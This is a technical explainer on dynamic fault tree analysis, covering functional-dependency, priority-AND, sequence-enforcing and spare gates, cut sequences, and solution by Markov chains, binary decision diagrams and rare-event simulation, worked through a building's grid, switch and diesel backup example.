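In many trees, an OR gate can replace the FDEP gate. Suppose a flood in the pump room ruins both pumps. The analyst can replace "pump A fails" with "pump A breaks OR flood" and do the same for pump B. Elderhalli and colleagues proved that, in general, a dependent event occurs at the earlier of its own failure time and the trigger's, which is how an OR gate behaves. If each pump has a 10 per cent chance of breaking and the flood has a 1 per cent chance, the probability of losing both pumps is 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.01), or 1.99 per cent. Multiplying the two OR gates' probabilities would give only 1.19 per cent, the same mistake as with the shared power cable. The minimal cut sets are {flood} and {pump A, pump B}, which a static tree can handle.

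Feedback loops take a little more care to model with OR gates than with FDEP gates. In an example from Junges, a power supply needs a cooling unit, and the cooling unit runs on that power supply. Two FDEP gates can represent this directly, with each unit's failure triggering the other's. With OR gates, each failure would be part of the other's definition, so the tree would contain a cycle. To avoid this, the analyst has to separate the faults that start inside each unit from those that come from the other, and then model both units as failing if either has an internal fault.

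An OR gate used as an input to a spare gate can introduce an error. For example, if a flood can ruin the idle diesel generator, the analyst might make "diesel breaks OR flood" the standby input. The flood is then part of the standby and stays inactive until the grid fails. If the whole standby is cold, floods cannot occur in the model while the grid is up. The analyst can avoid this by giving the flood its own dormancy factor of 1, or by keeping the flood outside the spare gate and connecting it to the diesel with an FDEP gate, which does not pass activation back to its trigger. Dugan and colleagues point out that such a trigger is the only way for a cold spare to fail while idle.

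In a newer version of the functional-dependency gate, called a probabilistic dependency, the trigger causes the dependent events with probability p. Junges gives the example of a motor at a railway crossing whose failure breaks the changeover switch with probability 0.2.

### One trigger, two ordered inputs

The OR replacement is also unreliable when the dependent events feed a PAND gate. Suppose lightning can destroy the building's switch and cut off the grid at the same instant. In the tree, the switch is the left input of a PAND gate and the grid is the right input, and an FDEP gate makes both fail when lightning strikes. Does a strike make the PAND gate fail?

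Junges sets out this case in his thesis and shows that the answer depends on what "triggers" means. If the two dependent events occur simultaneously, the convention for ties determines the result, so an inclusive gate fails and a strict gate does not. But a cause normally comes before its effect, so in some interpretations the dependent events follow the trigger one at a time, separated by infinitesimal steps. Either the switch or the grid then fails first, and the tree does not determine which.

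The choice can make a large difference. Suppose, with invented rates, that the switch fails at 0.1 per year, the grid at 0.5, as in the town with the worse grid, and lightning strikes at 0.02 per year. Within a year, there is a 1.8 per cent chance that the switch breaks first and the grid goes down later, on its own or through lightning, and a 1.5 per cent chance that lightning strikes while both are still working.

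| How the triggered failures occur | Effect of a strike while both parts work | Chance that the PAND gate fails within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Together, inclusive gate | The gate fails | 3.3% |
| Together, strict gate | The gate can no longer fail | 1.8% |
| One at a time, in either order | Depends on which goes first | 1.8% to 3.3% |

The five published interpretations that Junges and colleagues compare differ on this point. Two pass a trigger's failure to all its dependent events before evaluating any other gate, so the switch and the grid fail together. One evaluates the other gates before passing on each triggered failure, so the PAND gate can react to the loss of the grid before the loss of the switch has registered. The remaining two allow these steps to interleave in any order. When the tree leaves a choice open, two of the five interpretations settle it at random, with equal weights.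 The other three leave it unresolved, so an analyst can calculate only a lowest and a highest probability.

Programs in use also give different results for the same tree. *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis* (Katoen, 2023) reports the results of two programs for a tree with the same form and rates as the one for the building whose switch draws power from the grid. DFTCalc gave a failure probability of 0.0175 and Storm gave 0.3935, more than twenty times as much. The tree contains no FDEP gate, and the difference comes entirely from the order in which the programs pass failures upwards.

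In the building example, an OR gate makes the switch unusable whenever the grid fails. Elderhalli and colleagues proved that an FDEP gate is equivalent to this OR gate in their algebra, where every event has a definite time, but the equivalence may not hold in a program that processes simultaneous failures one by one. Under the rules that Junges and colleagues list for Storm, replacing the OR gate with an FDEP gate would make the PAND gate register the grid failure before the switch failure and become fail-safe. The probability would then drop from 39.35 per cent to 1.75 per cent.

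Spare gates have a similar problem, known as a spare race. In another of Junges's examples, two radios depend on one power supply, and each can switch to a battery if the supply fails. If only one battery is left when that happens, both radios try to claim it at the same moment. A system that needs both radios fails no matter which one gets the battery. If one radio is enough but the antenna of radio 1 has already broken, the system survives only if radio 2 gets the battery. The commercial software described in PTC's *Functional Dependency Gate* settles such conflicts by the left-to-right order in which the parts connect to the FDEP gate. Drawing the same parts in a different order could therefore change the calculated probability.

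According to Junges, Merle and colleagues argue that fault trees should not leave such choices open, because designers of critical infrastructure should make it behave predictably. Junges replies that people do not always follow a set policy, and that there may not be one yet during design. His reply seems right for systems that depend on human decisions, where giving a range of probabilities is more honest than giving a single figure based on an arbitrary rule. If a machine follows a fixed rule, the analyst should find out what it is and include it in the tree.

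Some combinations of gates have no consistent interpretation. One example is a strict priority-OR gate that fails if A occurs before B, and whose failure triggers B. When A occurs, the gate fails and B occurs at the same instant. A therefore did not occur strictly before B, so the gate should not have failed. Junges and colleagues exclude such trees as ill-formed. According to *Fault Trees and Reliability Engineering*, a page on Junges's website, these difficulties arise because engineers developed and defined each gate independently of the others.

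In the lightning case, an analyst can avoid the dispute by asking what a strike does to the building. If it destroys the switch before the diesel can start, the building goes dark, and the analyst can write

(switch breaks PAND grid fails) OR (lightning POR grid fails)

Here "switch breaks" and "grid fails" cover only faults that lightning did not cause. The basic events are now independent, so ties have zero probability and the result is 3.3 per cent under either tie convention. If the diesel would start before the surge reaches the switch, the right expression is "switch breaks PAND (grid fails OR lightning)", which gives 1.8 per cent. Both expressions are better than an FDEP gate here because they make the assumption about lightning explicit.

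### Sequence-enforcing gates

A sequence-enforcing (SEQ) gate allows its inputs to occur only from left to right and excludes every other order from the model. In Junges's example, a pump with an electric motor fails once both a leak and a short circuit have occurred, but the short circuit cannot happen until water has leaked. The analyst joins the two events with an AND gate and adds a SEQ gate to exclude a short circuit without a prior leak.

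A PAND gate with the same inputs would allow the short circuit to come first, but would not fail in that case. According to Dugan and colleagues, the PAND gate detects whether events occur in a given order, while the SEQ gate forces them to occur in that order. Junges notes that an international standard mentions the SEQ gate only as an alternative to the PAND gate, and he considers this potentially misleading.

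Used correctly, a SEQ gate can represent a system that passes through stages. Joining the main pump and its cold spare with an AND gate and a SEQ gate gives the same 0.0047 as the spare gate, because the spare cannot fail until the main pump has. Dugan and colleagues also modeled warm spares this way. One set of basic events represented the processors before any failure. The first failure switched that set off through an FDEP gate and allowed a new set to begin, with rates for the remaining processors. However, spare gates cannot always replace SEQ gates, and Junges and colleagues reject a claim in the literature that they can.

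Using a SEQ gate is risky when the events can happen in a different order from the one it enforces. Suppose an analyst knows that the building loses power if the switch fails before the grid, but models this with an AND gate and a SEQ gate instead of a PAND gate. The table compares the results, again with failure rates of 0.1 per year for the switch and 0.5 for the grid.

| Gate | One year | Ten years | Unlimited time |
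|---|---|---|---|
| PAND | 1.75% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| AND with SEQ | 2.06% | 54.2% | 100% |

The error is modest over one year, but over ten years the enforced version gives more than three times the correct probability. In reality the grid usually fails first, after which the harmful order cannot occur. The SEQ gate prevents the grid from failing until the switch has failed, so the harmful order becomes certain over a long enough period.

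The same mistake understates the risk for the building as a whole. A SEQ gate applies to the grid failure wherever it appears in the tree, including under the spare gate with the diesel. The grid's chance of failing within the year falls from 39.3 per cent to 2.1 per cent, because the grid cannot fail in the model while the switch works. This removes the most common kind of blackout, in which the switch starts the diesel and the diesel later breaks down. If the diesel is a cold spare that fails at a rate of 0.2 per year once running, the correct chance of a blackout within the year is 5.6 per cent, but the tree with the SEQ gate gives 2.1 per cent.

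An analyst should therefore use a SEQ gate only when something makes the other order impossible, as the lack of water does for the short circuit. It is not enough that the other order is rare or has never happened. If damp air could also short the motor, the short circuit could come before any leak, and the SEQ gate would leave that sequence out of the whole tree.

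## Cut sequences

The gates described so far add order to the tree, but analysts also need order in the minimal cut sets they use to find a system's weak points. A cut sequence is a list of basic events that cause the top event when they occur in the listed order. To test a list, Ruijters and Stoelinga assume its events occur one after another and check whether the top event has occurred by the last one. A cut sequence is minimal if removing any event, while keeping the rest in order, leaves a list that no longer causes the top event.

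The building with a cold diesel has two minimal cut sets, {grid, switch} and {grid, diesel}, and two minimal cut sequences.

| Order of failures | Static cut set it contains | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, grid | {grid, switch} | Blackout when the grid fails |
| Grid, switch | {grid, switch} | The power stays on |
| Grid, diesel | {grid, diesel} | Blackout when the diesel fails |
| Diesel, grid | {grid, diesel} | Impossible, because a cold diesel cannot fail while idle |
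| Grid, switch, diesel | Both | Blackout, but not minimal, because "grid, diesel" is enough |

The sequence "grid, switch" contains a whole static cut set but causes no failure. Ruijters and Stoelinga analyze the same arrangement with a backup that can fail at any time, which makes "diesel, grid" a third minimal cut sequence. Both versions have the same cut sets, but the number of minimal cut sequences depends on whether the backup can fail while on standby.

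The static list is still partly useful. Ruijters and Stoelinga argue that if an analyst replaces the PAND and spare gates with AND gates and the FDEP gates with OR gates, the system can fail only if every event in at least one of the resulting cut sets has occurred. Preventing one event in each set would then prevent the top event. This doesn't hold when gates share a spare. For the motorbike with one spare wheel, the replacement gives the cut sets {front, spare} and {back, spare}, but the motorbike also stops if the front and back wheels both fail and the spare doesn't.

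### Generating the sequences

Tang and Dugan introduced cut sequences in 2004, along with a method for finding them. Edifor describes the steps in *Quantitative Analysis of Dynamic Safety-Critical Systems Using Temporal Fault Trees* (2014). The method splits each dynamic gate into a logical part and a timing part, so a PAND gate becomes an AND gate plus the rule that its inputs fail from left to right. It then sets the timing rules aside, finds the minimal cut sets of the remaining static tree, and uses the rules to put each set in order. In the building example, the rules "switch before grid" and "grid before diesel" turn the two cut sets into the two sequences.

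Static methods are fast, but this one reduces the list to minimal sets before considering order. According to Edifor, the result can include redundant or contradictory sequences. *Towards a unified definition of Minimal Cut Sequences* (Chaux, Roussel and colleagues, 2013) also reports that the method can produce too many sequences, some of them impossible in the system.

Following the steps literally can also lose a sequence, which is worse. Suppose the diesel has to stop for refuelling and needs the switch to restart. The building then loses power if the grid fails, the switch breaks while the diesel is running, and the diesel stops for fuel. The static step discards {grid, switch, fuel stop} because it contains the smaller set {grid, switch}. The timing rule then keeps only the order "switch, grid" for that smaller set, so no sequence on the list covers the blackout at the fuel stop.

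Merle and colleagues avoid this problem by simplifying the tree with their "before" algebra, which keeps the order in the expression throughout. For the version with a diesel that can fail at any time, the result is

building loses power = (grid AND diesel) OR (grid AND (switch before grid))

Chaux and colleagues point out that the expression doesn't enumerate the sequences. Its first bracket covers both orders of the grid and diesel failures, so it is shorter than a list would be. Zhang and colleagues use a similar shorthand, attaching an ordering rule only to the cut sets that need one. With Liu and colleagues' method, the analyst builds the sequences of a large tree from those of its subtrees, which saves work when the same parts appear in many cut sets.

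### When parts can be repaired

All these methods assume that a failed part stays failed. With repair, a part can fail and recover any number of times, so the list of cut sequences is infinite. Chaux and colleagues represent the system as a finite set of states, with failures and repairs as the moves between them. They keep only the sequences from which all the others can be generated by adding failures or by inserting events that don't change the outcome, such as a failure and its repair.

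Their example adds a third part to the logic of the building's switch and grid. The system fails if part 3 is down, or if parts 1 and 2 are both down and the latest failure of part 1 came before the latest failure of part 2. It has 161 sequences that never return to an earlier state, and the method reduces these to two, the failure of part 3 and the failure of part 1 followed by that of part 2. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows faster than the factorial of the length of the longest sequence that never returns to an earlier state.

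This approach handles the case that the PAND gate could not, in which the grid fails and recovers before the switch breaks, then fails again. Removing the grid's first failure and its recovery leaves "switch, grid", which is already on the list. The definition is still not settled for every kind of system. In *Finding the minimal cut sequences of dynamic, repairable, and reconfigurable systems*, Piriou, Faure and Lesage (2022) found earlier definitions unsuitable for systems that can be both repaired and reconfigured, and proposed a new one.

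### How much probability each order carries

The events in a cut set of n events can occur in n! (n factorial) orders, which is 2 for two events, 6 for three, 24 for four and 120 for five. If the events are independent, have constant rates and are each unlikely to occur within the period, each order accounts for about 1/n! of the set's probability.

As with two rare failures in a PAND gate, no order has an advantage. For three events A, B and C with rates a, b and c, the chance that all three occur by time t is about (at)(bt)(ct), and each of the six orders has a sixth of that:

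P(A, then B, then C, all by t) ≈ abct³/6

For n events, the corresponding figure is the product of the n rates, multiplied by tⁿ and divided by n!.

Fussell and colleagues derived an exact formula for any number of events, which Edifor quotes. For three it becomes

P(A, then B, then C, all by t) = ab/[(b+c)(a+b+c)] − [a/(a+b)]·exp(−ct) + [c/(b+c)]·exp(−(b+c)t) − [bc/((a+b)(a+b+c))]·exp(−(a+b+c)t)

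Over a long period only the first term remains. It is the chance that A comes first of the three, a/(a+b+c), multiplied by the chance that B then comes before C, b/(b+c).

The table applies the formula to invented rates of 0.01 per year for A, 0.02 for B and 0.03 for C. It compares the order that starts with the slowest event to the one that starts with the fastest.

| Period | Chance that all three occur | Share in the order A, B, C | Share in the order C, B, A |
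|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0006% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 0.45% | 15.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 years | 51.9% | 10.3% | 24.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 6.7% | 33.3% |

Over one year, the shares for A, B, C and C, B, A are both within a fifth of a percentage point of one sixth, even though C is three times as frequent as A. Over a hundred years, C, B, A is more than twice as likely as A, B, C. The formula abct³/6 becomes inaccurate sooner than the one-sixth approximation does. For A, B, C, it gives 0.10 per cent over ten years, when the exact figure is 0.07 per cent, and 100 per cent over a hundred years, when the exact figure is 5.3 per cent. For longer periods, it is safer to calculate the AND gate's probability exactly and divide by six, though this still gives 8.7 per cent over a hundred years.

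If the three rates are equal, each order has exactly a sixth of the probability over any period, because the events are interchangeable. The 1/n! share therefore becomes unreliable over long periods only when the rates differ. It can also be wrong over short periods. A part that wears out tends to fail late, so the orders in which it comes last are more likely. If one failure raises the rate of another, the orders in which the first precedes the second become more likely. A cold diesel is the extreme case, since "grid, diesel" accounts for all of its set's probability and "diesel, grid" for none.

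An analyst can also include the share of dangerous orders in a static tree. PTC's *SAE Gates and Order-Dependent Events* describes an example from the aircraft guideline ARP4761 in which an AND gate has an extra event whose probability is the required order factor. For three rare events with one dangerous order, this factor would be one sixth. The extra event becomes a fourth member of the cut set, so an analyst who judges sets by their size must not count it.

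### What order does to a cut set's rank

Taking order into account does not necessarily change which cut set matters most. With a cold diesel, each of the building's cut sets has only one dangerous order. This roughly halves each static probability, so {grid, diesel} is still about twice as likely as {grid, switch}. If the diesel ran all the time, either order of grid and diesel failures would be dangerous, so {grid, diesel} would keep its full static probability and be nearly four times as likely as "switch, grid".

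The ranking can reverse when sets differ in how many of their orders are dangerous. Suppose one set has three events, each with a 10 per cent chance of occurring within the year, and another has two events, each with a 2 per cent chance. In a static tree, the set of three ranks first, at 0.1 per cent against 0.04 per cent. But if only one of its six orders causes the top event, its probability drops to 0.017 per cent, which puts it below the pair. If the only ordering requirement is that one particular event comes before another, three of the six orders are dangerous, and the set stays ahead at 0.05 per cent. An analyst therefore needs to count the dangerous orders before discounting a large set.

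Edifor calculated such a ranking for an aircraft fuel system with hypothetical failure rates, using Fussell-Vesely importance, which is a sequence's probability divided by that of the top event. Of the 26 minimal cut sequences, the most important in the first hour, at 63 per cent, was a pair of parts whose failure was dangerous in either order. The second, at 32 per cent, was a pair with the same failure rates that had to fail in one particular order while a third part still worked. A static tree that ignored order would have ranked the two pairs equal. The third sequence contributed only 2 per cent, mainly because one of its parts had a much lower failure rate. In this system, order changed importance by a factor of two, far less than the differences in failure rates did.

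For a pair of events, correcting for order may not be worth much effort, because a factor of two is often smaller than the uncertainty in the rates. For four events with one dangerous order, the factor is 24. The events also have to be independent, and that assumption is hardest to check in large cut sets, because each additional event could share a cause with any of the others.

Leaving out order can also make a cut set look smaller than it should be. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) compares two static trees for the same order-dependent system. Both include a cut set that does not always cause a failure. This set is a pair of events in one tree and a single event in the other, which makes the second tree's calculated probability of the top event much higher. The single-event set is also more misleading, because engineers usually look first for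 failures that can cause a system to fail on their own.

Order can matter even for a cut set with only one event, because an earlier protective event outside the set can prevent the failure. If a flood alone is enough to ruin the building, "flood" is a minimal cut sequence of length one. But if the staff close the flood barrier first, the sequence is "barrier closes, flood" and the building stays dry. Chaux and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that no additional failure can prevent the system from failing. That assumption is reasonable for broken parts but not for a tree that includes protective actions. In such a tree, the analyst has to write the entry as "flood before barrier closes", because listing {flood} alone counts every flood as a disaster.

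## Solving a dynamic fault tree: Markov chains and simulation

The formulas for PAND and spare gates cover a single ordered pair or a single standby part, but a tree that combines several dynamic gates rarely has a ready-made formula. Analysts either convert the tree into a Markov chain and solve that, or simulate the system many times and count how often it fails.

The building in the town with the worse grid is small enough to show both methods. Its invented failure rates are 0.5 per year for the grid, 0.1 for the switch and 0.2 for the diesel generator. The generator is a cold spare, so it cannot fail while idle. The first version of the example assumes no repairs.

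### The power supply as a Markov chain

A Markov chain needs a list of states and the rate of each move between them. The building has four states.

| State | Condition of the building | Possible moves, with yearly rates |
|---|---|---|
| W | Everything works | Grid fails, to D (0.5); switch fails, to S (0.1) |
| D | Grid down, running on diesel | Diesel fails, to F (0.2) |
| S | Switch failed, grid still up | Grid fails, to F (0.5) |
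| F | No power | None |

The chain represents the order of failures by the path the building takes between states. If the switch fails first, the building moves from W to S, and a grid failure then moves it to F. If the grid fails first, the building moves from W to D, where a later switch failure changes nothing and so needs no move. The chain represents the cold diesel by having no move out of W or S that involves a diesel failure.

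Let W, D, S and F also stand for the probability of being in each state at time t. In a short time dt, a building in state W has a chance of 0.6·dt of leaving it, because the grid and the switch fail at a combined rate of 0.6. Each probability changes by what flows in minus what flows out:

dW/dt = −0.6·W

dS/dt = 0.1·W − 0.5·S

dD/dt = 0.5·W − 0.2·D

dF/dt = 0.5·S + 0.2·D

The building starts in W with probability 1. The solutions are

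W = exp(−0.6t)

S = exp(−0.5t) − exp(−0.6t)

D = 1.25 × [exp(−0.2t) − exp(−0.6t)]

F = 1 − W − S − D

S is the chance that the grid is still up minus the chance that the grid and the switch are both still up. The factor 1.25 in D is 0.5/(0.6 − 0.2).

After one year, W is 0.5488, S is 0.0577 and D is 0.3374. They add up to 0.9439, which leaves a blackout probability of 0.0561.

We can calculate each cut sequence's contribution from the same figures. The building leaves W within the year with probability 0.4512, and one departure in six is to S, so it enters S with probability 0.0752. The probability that it enters S and is still there at the end of the year is 0.0577. The difference, 0.0175, is the probability of the sequence "switch, grid", and it matches the result of the PAND formula. The other five departures in six are to D, with a probability of 0.3760. Subtracting 0.3374, the probability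 that the building is running on diesel at the end of the year, leaves 0.0386 for "grid, diesel". The two sequence probabilities add up to 0.0561, the total probability of failure within the year.

The static tree, grid AND (switch OR diesel), gives a probability of 0.3935 × 0.2592, or 10.2 per cent. This is too high, and correcting the tree's two errors one at a time shows how much each contributes.

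| Model | Chance of a blackout within one year |
|---|---|
| Static tree | 10.2% |
| Switch failures count only if they come before the grid failure | 8.6% |
| The diesel also cannot fail while idle | 5.6% |

For this building, the idle diesel matters more than the order in which the switch and the grid fail. An analyst who added a PAND gate but left the diesel under a plain AND gate would remove only about a third of the error.

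The chain also gives the average time until a blackout. The building spends 1/0.6 years in W on average, and then either 1/0.5 years in S or 1/0.2 years in D:

1.67 + (1/6 × 2) + (5/6 × 5) = 6.2 years

The static tree gives 4.1 years. The mix of causes also changes over time. "Switch, grid" accounts for 31 per cent of blackouts in the first year but one in six in the long run, because a running diesel takes longer to fail than the grid.

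### State-space explosion

A four-state chain is small enough to solve on paper, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of parts. If each of n parts is either working or failed, there are 2ⁿ combinations. If the chain also had to record the order of every failure, the number of states would be about 2.72 times n!. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations but almost 9.9 million ordered histories. Twenty parts have about a million combinations and 6.6 billion billion ordered histories.

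Real trees fall between these extremes because order matters only under some of the gates. *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods* (Katoen and Stoelinga, 2017) reports that trees with hundreds of elements are not unusual in practice, and that their Markov chains still have millions or even billions of states. Generating these states takes far more time than solving the equations afterwards.

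Most remedies avoid states that make no difference to the result. For example, the building's three parts have 16 ordered failure histories, including the one with no failures, but its chain uses only four states. It stops tracking the switch once the building runs on diesel, and stops tracking everything else once the power is off. Programs can find such irrelevant parts automatically. They can also use symmetry. If ten identical pumps feed a k-out-of-n gate, the program need only record how many have failed, which takes 11 states instead of 1,024.

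The program CORAL builds the chain one element at a time and merges equivalent states after each step, so it never has to hold the full chain in memory. Katoen and Stoelinga compare it with Galileo, the leading earlier program, on a tree for a fault-tolerant processor of the type Dugan and colleagues had studied. Galileo's largest chain had 32,757 states and took over three and a half hours, while CORAL needed at most 1,325 states and 65 seconds. But merging also takes time, and on a heart-assist system with a very small chain, CORAL took 94 seconds while Galileo took one.

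### Rewriting the tree and exploring part of it

An analyst can also simplify the tree before generating any states. For example, if one OR gate feeds another, a single larger OR gate can replace both. A program can apply such rules automatically, as long as each replacement preserves the probability and average time of the top event. Katoen and Stoelinga describe 29 rules and a test on 183 trees, which came from seven mostly industrial case studies with varying parameters. With a limit of two hours and 8 gigabytes per tree, DFTCalc, the successor to CORAL, solved 125 trees without rewriting and 174 with it. For the trees it could solve both ways, rewriting cut the total time from 41.3 to 18.4 hours. The rewriting typically took 7 to 12 seconds per tree.

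The 183 trees are variants of a few designs, so the gain of 49 trees does not mean that rewriting would make a similar share of trees solvable in general. It does show that how an analyst draws a tree can determine whether a program can solve it.

A third approach is to generate only part of the chain and calculate bounds on the blackout probability. Suppose a program explores the building's states only up to the first failure. Assuming that any second failure cuts the power gives a pessimistic bound of 7.3 per cent within a year. Assuming that all the remaining parts must fail gives an optimistic bound of 0.4 per cent. The true probability, 5.6 per cent, lies between them. If the requirement is a probability below 10 per cent, the pessimistic bound already meets it and the analyst can stop. If the required limit lies between the bounds, the program explores more states until the bounds are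 tight enough to show whether the building meets it.

Katoen and Stoelinga report that this method took only minutes to solve some trees that had exhausted the computer's memory, when the bounds on the average time to failure had to agree to within 10 per cent. The pessimistic bound settled quickly, and 90 to 99 per cent of the computation went into the optimistic one. This suits safety work, where the pessimistic bound is usually the one that matters.

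*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019), a study of automated driving done with BMW, used bounds of this kind. The analysis took minutes on trees with up to 300 elements, which the researchers believed were the largest real-life dynamic fault trees in the literature. The failure rates were only illustrative, so the study is evidence about the method's speed but not about the safety of any car.

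### Solving independent parts separately

The calculation shrinks most when parts of the tree do not affect one another. Suppose a company owns ten buildings like this one in ten towns, each with its own grid, switch and diesel. A single chain for all of them would have 4¹⁰ states, just over a million. But events in one building do not change the failure rates in another, so the analyst can solve the four-state chain once and treat "building loses power" as a basic event with a probability of 0.0561. An ordinary OR gate then gives a 44 per cent chance that at least one building loses power within the year.

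Engineers call such an independent part a module. If two of the buildings shared a grid, they would belong in the same module. The replacement is also safe only under static gates, where the calculation requires just the probability that the module has failed by time t. Under a PAND gate, it would require the whole distribution of the module's failure time, which is generally not exponential even if all the module's parts fail at constant rates.

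After the replacement, the remaining tree is static, and a program can solve it with a binary decision diagram (BDD). A BDD is a chart of yes-or-no questions about basic events, each leading to another question or to an answer. For the building's static tree, it first asks whether the grid has failed. If not, there is no blackout. If so, it asks whether the switch has failed, and only if the switch still works does it ask about the diesel. At each question, the program weights the two branches by their probabilities, which gives

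0.3935 × [0.0952 + (0.9048 × 0.1813)] = 0.102

Each path through a BDD tests an event at most once, so a BDD handles shared events correctly and does not count one failed power cable as two independent failures. Its size depends heavily on the order in which events are tested, and finding a good order is still an open research problem.

Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, combined these steps in Storm, a free program for analysing probabilistic models. Storm finds the modules that contain dynamic gates, solves each as a Markov chain, and uses a BDD for the rest. On a test set of 124 dynamic trees, with a limit of five minutes each, the combined method solved nearly all of them within a second. It was often several orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole tree as a single Markov chain.

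This test somewhat favours the method. Basgöze and colleagues adapted 56 of the 124 trees themselves, and made 40 of those by inserting one small dynamic part into a static tree from an existing collection. The combined method solved each of those 40 in a tenth of a second, compared with up to 100 seconds for Storm's older method, which could split a tree only directly below the top event. When dynamic gates sit near the top and connect most of the tree, the combined method can separate little of it, and the state explosion remains. The method also does not combine modules' average failure times, because the average time until two modules have both failed cannot be calculated from their separate averages alone.

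### Repair

A Markov chain can still model a system with repair, but some of the earlier simplifications may no longer hold. Suppose the grid comes back after a month on average, a rate of 12 per year, while nobody repairs the switch or the diesel. Once the grid is back, the building needs the switch again for the next outage, so the switch's condition matters even while the diesel is running. The chain therefore needs a fifth state, in which the building runs on diesel with a broken switch. If the grid returns while the chain is in that state, the chain moves to S instead of W.

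The chance of at least one blackout within the year falls from 5.6 to 2.7 per cent. The part due to diesel breakdowns drops from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent, because the diesel rarely has to run for long. The part due to a broken switch rises from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent, because the grid can now fail early in the year, recover, and fail again after the switch has broken.

Repair can also link parts that fail independently. If one crew serves all ten buildings, a long repair at one delays repairs at the others, so the buildings are no longer separate modules. The model must then include the order in which the crew takes up its jobs. Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019), *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, set this order with an element called a repair box. Repairs also make it useful to measure availability, the long-run share of time that the system works. A building with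 many short blackouts can have high availability and still be very likely to lose power at some point in the year.

### Waiting times that are not exponential

The constant rates of a Markov chain do not suit a part that wears out, whose failure rate rises with age. The usual workaround is to divide the part's life into stages, each with a constant rate, that it must pass through in turn before it fails.

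For example, suppose the running diesel goes from good to worn and then from worn to failed, each at a rate of 0.4 per year. It still lasts five years on average, but a new machine now rarely fails early. With no repairs, the chance of a blackout from a diesel breakdown within the first year therefore falls from 3.9 to 0.9 per cent. This drop, by a factor of about four, is larger than any change that correcting for order made in this building.

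More stages can approximate almost any distribution, but each one adds states. Events at fixed times, such as an inspection exactly every six months, need an especially long series of stages to keep them from falling at random moments. For large systems with wear, fixed inspections and shared repair crews, analysts therefore usually turn to simulation. Katoen and Stoelinga describe several such studies of Dutch railways. One, on the insulated joints that help detect trains, found that the existing maintenance policy was close to the cheapest available.

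### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation generates many possible histories of the system and counts those that end in the top event. For a tree without repairs, each run has four steps:

1. Draw a random failure time for every basic event. For a constant rate λ, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate −ln(u)/λ.
2. Sort the events by time.
3. Go through them in order and update the gates after each one. If a cold spare comes into use, start its clock at that moment.
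4. Record a 1 if the top event has occurred by time t, and a 0 otherwise.

The estimated probability is the average of these ones and zeros.

In one run for the building, u is 0.70 for the grid and 0.95 for the switch, so the grid fails after 0.71 years and the switch after 0.51. Because the switch fails first, the building loses power when the grid fails, and the run counts as a 1. In another run, the grid again fails after 0.71 years, but the switch lasts 9.2 years and the diesel breaks down after running for 0.20 years. The building loses power at about 0.91 years, so this run also counts as a 1. If the diesel had run for 0.30 years, the blackout would have come just after the end of the year, and the run would have counted as a 0.

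Each run has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability, so the average of N independent runs has a standard error of

√[p(1 − p)/N]

With 10,000 runs and a p of 0.056, the standard error is 0.0023. About 95 per cent of the time, the estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. That gives a range of about 5.2 to 6.1 per cent, which is enough to rule out the static tree's 10.2 per cent. The formula for the standard error does not contain the number of states, and the program needs to store only the current state of the system. Simulation can therefore handle trees that are far too large for a Markov chain. One railway tree in the tests by Budde and colleagues had 42 elements and roughly 7 × 10⁷³ states.

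Simulation, however, gives only an estimate with a margin of error. Ghadhab and colleagues chose a Markov chain for their vehicle study because they wanted guaranteed bounds. Katoen and Stoelinga doubt that the loss of exactness matters much, because the failure rates themselves are often estimates from measurements or expert opinion.

### How many runs a rare event needs

For rare events, the main difficulty is that the margin of error is large relative to the probability. When p is small, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(Np), so it depends on Np, the expected number of failures in the sample. If a failure has a one-in-a-million probability, a million runs will produce one failure on average, with a 37 per cent chance of producing none.

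To estimate a probability p to within 10 per cent of its true value with 95 per cent confidence, the simulation needs approximately (1.96/0.1)²/p runs, or about 384/p. The building example needs about 6,500 runs, slightly fewer than this approximation gives, because its p is not very small. A one-in-a-million event needs about 384 million runs, and a one-in-a-hundred-million event needs about 38 billion.

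Rare-event simulation reduces this number in two main ways. Importance sampling makes failures more likely in the simulation and then gives each one less weight. In an example from Budde and colleagues, a coin lands heads once in 80 tosses. The program can simulate a coin that lands heads once in eight and count each head as a tenth. A thousand tosses then produce about 125 heads, and 125 × 0.1/1,000 gives the right probability of 0.0125. The estimate has about an eleventh of the variance it would have if the program simulated the original coin, so it needs about an eleventh of the tosses for the same precision.

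Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged but starts extra runs from promising points. When a run comes closer to the top event, the program saves that point and starts several new runs from it. Suppose a one-in-a-million event requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has occurred. Estimating each step separately might use about 21,000 short runs per step, or about 125,000 in total. Matching that accuracy with full runs would take 384 million, about 3,000 times as many. This is an ideal case because it assumes that the steps are known in advance and that all runs reaching a step have the same chance of going further.

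The program needs to score how close a run is to failure, and in a dynamic fault tree the score has to account for the order of failures. Budde and colleagues derive it from the gates. Under an AND gate, each failed input raises the score. Under a PAND gate, a failure of the right-hand input raises the score only if the left-hand input has already failed. Otherwise, it lowers the score because the gate can no longer fail. Automating this step is useful in practice because an expert would normally have to design a score for each system.

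They compared splitting with plain simulation on 26 repairable trees, giving each method the same computing time. Plain simulation was competitive for the more common failures but did worse than splitting at probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. For one tree with a probability of about 4.7 in ten million, ten three-hour runs of plain simulation produced no usable estimate, while one version of splitting succeeded in five out of ten runs, though no version was best on every tree.

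### When closeness to failure depends on the clock

Scores based only on which parts have failed can be misleading if failure times fall within narrow ranges. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that resembles the building. A backup battery needs replacing every 9.8 to 12 time units, and the work takes at most 0.1. The grid first fails after 18 to 20 units. The system loses power only if the grid fails while the battery is being replaced. This can happen during the second replacement only if both battery periods are close to 9.8 and the grid lasts almost 20. At the start, every part works in every run, so every run gets the same score, even though the times already drawn make an early failure possible in only some of them.

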